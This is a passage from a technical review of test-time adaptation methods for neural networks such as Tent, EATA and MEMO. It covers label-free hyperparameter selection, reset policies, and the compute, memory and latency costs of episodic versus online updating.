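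PeTTA slows its updates as its features drift from the source data. Hoang and colleagues' ablation changed its learning rate and its penalty together, so the effect of the learning rate alone is again uncertain.

Lowering the learning rate over time would limit how far the parameters can move in total. If each step were 0.1% smaller than the last, the whole stream could never move them further than 1,000 steps at the initial rate would under the same constant gradient. But by the time a new shift arrived, the rate might be too low for the model to adapt much. An adaptive method therefore has to detect, without labels, when larger steps are useful again.

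Adjusting settings is difficult with the signals now in use. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers medical image segmentation, reports that entropy and consistency between predictions fluctuate considerably under shift and noise. Methods that use them to adjust settings therefore perform unevenly across medical centers. The benchmark recommends research on deciding for each case whether to update, how much and in which layers. With episodic updating, a bad decision would affect only that case.

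### Choosing settings without labels

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* that choosing the settings with the lowest entropy, the obvious rule for an entropy-minimizing method, can fail badly. They tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum for each method, plus eight more for methods with extra settings, such as EATA, and compared several ways of choosing among them. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen settings with batches of ten images.

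| Selection rule | CIFAR-100-C: Tent | EATA | MEMO | ImageNet-C: Tent | EATA | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 5.3% | 21.0% | 61.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 22.6% |
| Most consistent predictions on altered copies | 59.6% | 58.6% | 59.3% | 29.8% | 23.4% | 24.4% |
| Best accuracy on another dataset | 59.6% | 61.9% | 61.1% | 31.1% | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| Best accuracy on source data after adapting | 59.9% | 61.8% | 60.7% | 28.0% | 28.9% | 24.2% |
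| Best accuracy on 100 labeled test images | 59.2% | 62.0% | 60.9% | 30.3% | 32.3% | 23.6% |
| Best accuracy on all test labels | 60.2% | 62.4% | 61.3% | 31.4% | 36.0% | 25.0% |

The source model scored 53.6% on CIFAR-100-C and 18.0% on ImageNet-C. With settings chosen for low entropy, Tent scored 5.3% and 1.5%. This selection rule favors settings that make the model collapse, because a model that confidently gives every image the same label has very low entropy.

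MEMO, the only method that resets at every step, stayed within 2.5 points of its best result under all the rules in the table. Cygert and colleagues take this as evidence that resets make tuning safer. This is consistent with the movement formula, since a bad learning rate can act for only one update. But MEMO's stability may be partly due to the settings tested. Momentum has no effect on a single step with a fresh optimizer, so several of MEMO's eight combinations could be effectively identical. MEMO also uses a different loss and updates every weight, and the comparison doesn't include an episodic version of Tent.

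Among the rules that need no labels, consistency worked fairly well for Tent but left EATA more than 12 points below its best result on ImageNet-C. Checking accuracy on source data excluded collapsed models well, but it requires labeled source images and often missed the best settings. Labels for just 100 test images usually led to a result within a point of the best, although EATA on ImageNet-C fell 3.7 points short. An accuracy estimate from 100 images has a standard error of about 5 points when accuracy is 60%, but it is precise enough to tell a working model from a collapsed one, and choosing a collapsed model loses the most accuracy.

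A search should also include the option of not adapting. On DomainNet-126, which shows objects in several visual styles, Tent reached 52.2% accuracy with the best settings on the grid, even though they were chosen using every test label. The source model reached 54.7% without adaptation.

### What held-out corruptions can tell

Someone with labeled source images can corrupt them artificially and choose settings by testing on them. For an episodic method, this test can be short because the predictions on one batch don't depend on earlier batches. A random sample of batches gives a fair estimate for a stream of any length, as long as the real inputs resemble the test inputs. Changing the learning rate drastically is a useful check. If the predictions stay the same, the program is probably predicting before it updates, so the steps never affect the output.

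For an online method, the test must also match the stream's length. Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C test data ten times and ran Tent with settings chosen on another dataset. Accuracy was 59.6% on the original stream and 28.7% on the longer one. Tent could still reach 60.4% on the longer stream with the best settings, but the transferred settings were unsafe. We would expect this from the formula when $N$ grows tenfold and the learning rate stays the same.

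A scheduled reset makes testing easier because it limits how long a model can drift. An engineer can test intervals of $T$ batches under many conditions instead of simulating a stream that may run for years. The tests should still include intervals in which the distribution shift changes.

Even settings tuned on a long held-out stream may not transfer to new data. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) used labels to choose learning rates on a long ImageNet-C stream, then applied them to other datasets. This improved AdaContrast and RoTTA, but CoTTA did better with its default rate. In Cygert and colleagues' experiment, settings chosen for EATA on CIFAR-100-C gave 14.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C, below the source model, even though the stream wasn't longer. The move from a hundred classes to a thousand may partly explain this, because EATA's filters depend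 on how predictions spread over classes.

Selecting better images for adaptation might make learning rates easier to transfer. *Ramen* (2026), a method for vision-language models, adapts on images retrieved from a memory rather than relying mainly on the incoming batch. Its best learning rate was similar across datasets and vision transformer sizes, and it outperformed plain entropy minimization over a wide range of rates.

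The amount of held-out data also matters when judging claims that a method needs little tuning. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* tuned ASR on 5% of one held-out CCC stream, which is about 375,000 of its 7.5 million images. That stream came from the same generator as the main test and had the same types of corruption. A hospital or carmaker would rarely have such a close match, and would do better to label a small sample from the actual stream and repeat the check as conditions change.

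## Compute per prediction

Resetting a model takes almost no computation. What makes episodic updating expensive is the number of gradient steps it needs before each prediction.

### A simple cost model

Let a forward pass on one input cost 1. A backward pass, which computes the gradients, costs about twice as much, according to *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). With $K$ gradient steps per batch, or $B$ altered copies of each image, the cost per input is

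$$\text{online Tent: } 3K, \qquad \text{episodic Tent: } 3K+1, \qquad \text{MEMO: } 3B+1$$

The extra 1 is the second forward pass, which an episodic method needs in order to predict with the updated parameters.

| Procedure | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model or statistics-only baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Online Tent, 1 step | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Online Tent, 10 steps | 10 | 10 | 30 |
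| Episodic Tent, 1 step | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Episodic Tent, 10 steps | 11 | 10 | 31 |
| MEMO, 4 copies | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| MEMO, 64 copies | 65 | 64 | 193 |

At the same step count, the online and episodic versions of Tent use nearly the same amount of compute, and an online method that predicts after updating uses exactly as much as an episodic one. The two policies differ mainly in how many steps they need per batch. ETA reached its peak accuracy after about 200 steps. An online method can spread those steps over 200 successive batches, using 3 units of compute per input, while an episodic method that took 200 steps on every batch would use 601.

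The model's estimate of the compute for Tent's backward pass is probably too high. About half the compute in an ordinary backward pass goes into gradients for the weights, nearly all of which Tent freezes. Tent still has to pass gradients back through the network to reach the earliest normalization layers. Sreeram and colleagues measured 38.7 milliseconds for a batch of 64 images without adaptation and 97.1 with online Tent, which is 2.5 times as long rather than the estimated 3 times.

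Adapting very few parameters doesn't reduce compute proportionally. Wu and colleagues adapted few parameters in their speech model, but some were in its early layers, so gradients have to be computed through most of the network. The model also has to generate its answer one token at a time, both before and after adaptation, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

### Memory

The compute estimate also leaves out memory. During ordinary prediction, a program can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. A backward pass uses many of those outputs again, so the program has to keep them.

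*Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured peak memory on networks that classify brain recordings. On the largest, Tent needed 2.94 GB, while T3A, which adjusts the final classifier without gradients, needed 1.52 GB. On the two smallest networks, Tent needed slightly less memory than T3A.

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) found a larger memory gap on a vision transformer that adapted to one image at a time. SAR used 2,996 MB, while ELaTTA, the paper's own gradient-free method, used 696 MB. They took similar times per image (0.037 and 0.042 seconds, respectively), so a small device may lack the memory for gradient updates even if it is fast enough to run them.

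Resetting the model after each prediction hardly affects peak memory use. MEMO's peak is high because it normally keeps the layer outputs for all the augmented copies of an image, even though it predicts on only that one image.

### How long MEMO takes

*MEMO* gives the time per image for a ResNet-50. Adjusting the normalization statistics with a single image took 0.025 seconds.

| Procedure | 4 copies | 64 copies |
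|---|---|---|
| Make copies and average their predictions, no update | 0.063 s | 0.774 s |
| MEMO | 0.104 s | 0.975 s |

With 64 copies, MEMO spent 79% of its time making the copies and running them forward. To separate these two parts, we assume that the remaining 0.200 seconds went to the backward pass and the final prediction, which account for 129 units in the model. The 64 forward passes would then take about 0.10 seconds, leaving 0.67 seconds, or 69% of the total, for making the copies. The same calculation for four copies gives 0.045 seconds, or 43%. Both results come to about 11 milliseconds per copy, so the estimates are at least consistent with each other.

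Zhang and colleagues made the copies one after another on ordinary processors and noted that a program could make them in parallel. By the estimate above, removing this delay would still leave about 0.3 seconds per image with 64 copies. Using fewer copies is simpler, and they found that just four or eight considerably lowered the error on ImageNet-R.

MEMO with 64 copies took 39 times as long as the single-image statistics adjustment, although the compute model predicts a factor of 193. The measured factor is smaller because a graphics card processes 64 copies together far more efficiently than 64 images one at a time, and the baseline also ran on one image at a time. MEMO is slower relative to a baseline that can use large batches. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images took 3.4 seconds without adaptation, 27.7 with RoTTA, 40.7 with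 CoTTA and 508.4 with MEMO, about 150 times the unadapted time.

These timings come from one RTX 4080, and the older ones from a TITAN RTX. MEMO isn't always much faster on a newer card, because researchers now use larger models. In the 2025 experiment with the vision transformer, it took 1.009 seconds per image.

### Filtering saves fewer seconds than passes

EATA's filter reduces the number of backward passes, at least on paper. Two papers counted the passes and measured the time for 50,000 images.

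| Source | Backward passes: Tent | EATA | Time: Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adapt in the Wild* | 50,000 | 26,196 | 110 s | 114 s |
| *SEVA* (2025) | 50,000 | 19,608 | 76 s | 84 s |

The compute model predicts savings of 32% and 41%, but EATA took slightly longer than Tent in both experiments. EATA's penalty for moving away from the source model adds some work but can't fully explain the difference. Sreeram and colleagues measured 97.7 milliseconds per batch for ETA, which has the same filter but no penalty, and 97.1 for Tent.

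The likely reason is that the program computes gradients for the whole batch at once and gives the rejected images a weight of zero, so the graphics card does nearly as much work as before. To save time, the program would have to repack the accepted images into a smaller batch, which would also change the statistics if the model uses batch normalization.

When images arrive one at a time, a method could skip the backward pass for any image it rejects. But Hwang and colleagues measured 817 seconds for EATA and 716 for Tent on the same stream with Gaussian noise, compared with 304 without adaptation. These timings don't support choosing EATA for speed, though its filter is still useful for accuracy.

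Skipping adaptation could save more compute in an episodic method, because each adaptation uses so much. Jiang and colleagues skipped 85% of CLIP's adaptations without losing accuracy. If MEMO could skip as many, it would still need 65 forward passes, one for the original image and one for each of its 64 copies, to decide whether to adapt. Adapting adds the equivalent of 129 more, so the average would be $65 + 0.15 \times 129 \approx 84$, less than half of MEMO's usual 193.

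### When the data do not wait

Most experiments let a method finish one batch before the next arrives. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, instead made the data arrive at a constant rate. If a batch arrives every $\gamma$ milliseconds and a method needs $\delta$ milliseconds to process one, it adapts to one batch in every

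$$C = \lceil \delta / \gamma \rceil$$

$\gamma$ is set to the time the source model needs for a forward pass. Suppose this is 40 milliseconds and Tent needs 97. The ratio $97/40 \approx 2.4$ rounds up to 3, so Tent adapts on the first batch, misses the next two, and adapts again on the fourth. A second copy of the network predicts on the missed batches with the most recent parameters. On a stream of 780 batches, Tent makes 260 updates.

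The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Alfarra and colleagues reset the model only between corruptions, so all the updating methods in the table except MEMO carry their updates from batch to batch.

| Method | Adapts to one batch in | Error, data wait | Error, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | – | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Statistics only | 1 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
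| EATA | 3 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SHOT | 3 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| CoTTA | 103 | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3% | 81.9% |

SAR falls from second place to fourth, behind SHOT and Tent, which are older and faster. EATA stays first. It adapts exactly as often as Tent, so its lead must come from better updates rather than from the fast filter that Alfarra and colleagues credit.

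MEMO loses almost all of its gain, as we would expect of any slow episodic method. Its updates help only the images it adapts to, so with one adaptation in 54, a gain of 5.7 points should shrink to $5.7/54 \approx 0.1$ points, which matches the measured gain. Tent's updates also help later batches. With a third of its updates, Tent kept 6.9 of the 11.2 points (62%) it had gained over recomputed statistics.

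Alfarra and colleagues did not test Tent with a reset after every batch. Under the cost model, if this version took ten steps per batch, it could adapt to only one batch in 31, so it would keep about 3% of its gain over the statistics-only baseline.

Missing some updates can help an online method. SHOT's error fell slightly at the constant rate. On streams that joined all the corruptions without a reset, Tent's average error fell from 84.6% to 65.6%, probably because it took a third as many steps and so its parameters stayed closer to the source model.

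The ranking also depends on how fast the data arrive. When Alfarra and colleagues slowed the stream to an eighth of its original speed, SAR could adapt to every batch and regained its lead over Tent. MEMO could keep up only if the stream were about 54 times slower than the source model.

### With only one copy of the model

The constant-rate test is lenient on slow methods because a second network fills in the predictions they miss, without its compute being counted. Alfarra and colleagues also ran a stricter version with one network, replacing the missing predictions with random guesses. Tent's error rose to 87.0%, worse than the source model's 82.0%.

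Sreeram and colleagues also objected to how the test rounds up processing time. If batches arrive every 100 milliseconds, the test treats a method that needs 101 milliseconds like one that needs 200, and it makes a method that finishes just after a batch arrives wait for the next one. Their version of the test uses one network and a buffer that holds the latest batch, and it counts missed batches as wrong.

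When batches arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, Tent processed 41.2% of them with 40.3% accuracy, for an overall score of 16.6%. The source model scored 18.2%, and recomputed statistics scored 30.8%. Tent would have needed about 75% accuracy on the batches it processed to reach 30.8%. It could process every batch when they arrived more than about 97 milliseconds apart.

If batches come in bursts or a person is waiting for each prediction, the time before the prediction matters more than the total time. Online Tent can return a prediction after 41 milliseconds and update afterward. Based on the same timings, a one-step episodic version would take about 138 milliseconds to return a prediction, and a ten-step version would take about a second.

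An engineer could also limit computation by adapting the model for a while and then freezing it. Sreeram and colleagues tried this with one second of extra computation per corruption. Tent used up the second after about 18 of 781 batches, and its accuracy on the remaining batches was 0.1%. SHOT-IM, a variant of SHOT that keeps the stored training statistics, scored 32.2% after freezing. Sreeram and colleagues attribute the failures to normalization statistics that methods such as Tent had accumulated from too few batches. Freezing only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, while still recomputing the statistics on each batch, should avoid this problem.

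### What a reset costs

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* reports times for batches of 64 images on a ResNet-50. ROID took 0.125 seconds per batch both with and without RDumb's periodic resets, and 0.200 seconds with ASR's triggered resets, an increase of 60%.

About a quarter of the increase came from adjusting ASR's settings during the stream, which requires predictions from both the source model and the adapted one. Computing Fisher information added less than 0.001 seconds. ASR's test for concentrated predictions needs only an average of the logits, so a more efficient implementation might remove much of the remaining overhead.

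Other triggers need extra forward passes. Hwang and colleagues' OriTTA reclassifies one stored image per class every 200 images. This adds 0.05 forward passes per incoming image with ten classes and five with a thousand. Running these five passes in large batches takes less time than running them separately. On their stream with Gaussian noise, OriTTA took 1,175 seconds in total, more than Tent or EATA but less than SAR's 1,961.

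Restoring the source model also requires a saved copy of the parameters that adaptation changes. The programs that Lim and colleagues timed saved all 25.5 million parameters, although only 53,100 were trainable. At four bytes per number, a complete copy takes 102 MB, while a copy of the trainable parameters alone takes 0.2 MB. MEMO needs the complete copy because it changes every weight.

### Serving many streams

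Because episodic predictions don't depend on each other, ten machines can process about ten times as many inputs as one, and any machine can take the next request.

A program could adapt to many single images in one batch on the same graphics card. If the network normalizes each image separately and only the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ change, each image can have its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$ while sharing the frozen weights with the others. MEMO can't do this as easily because every image gets a different set of weights.

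At 97.1 milliseconds per batch of 64, Tent can process about 660 images per second. Online updates to one stream have to happen in order, so more machines can't compute the next update before the current one finishes. They can share the work within a larger batch, or predict with slightly outdated parameters while one machine updates.

A service that adapts separately to each user or camera must also save each stream's state. For the ResNet-50, the affine parameters and their momentum take about 0.4 MB, so a thousand streams need roughly 0.4 GB. Saving a complete model for each stream would take 102 GB, without any optimizer state. The service must also load the right state for each request and prevent two machines from updating it at the same time.
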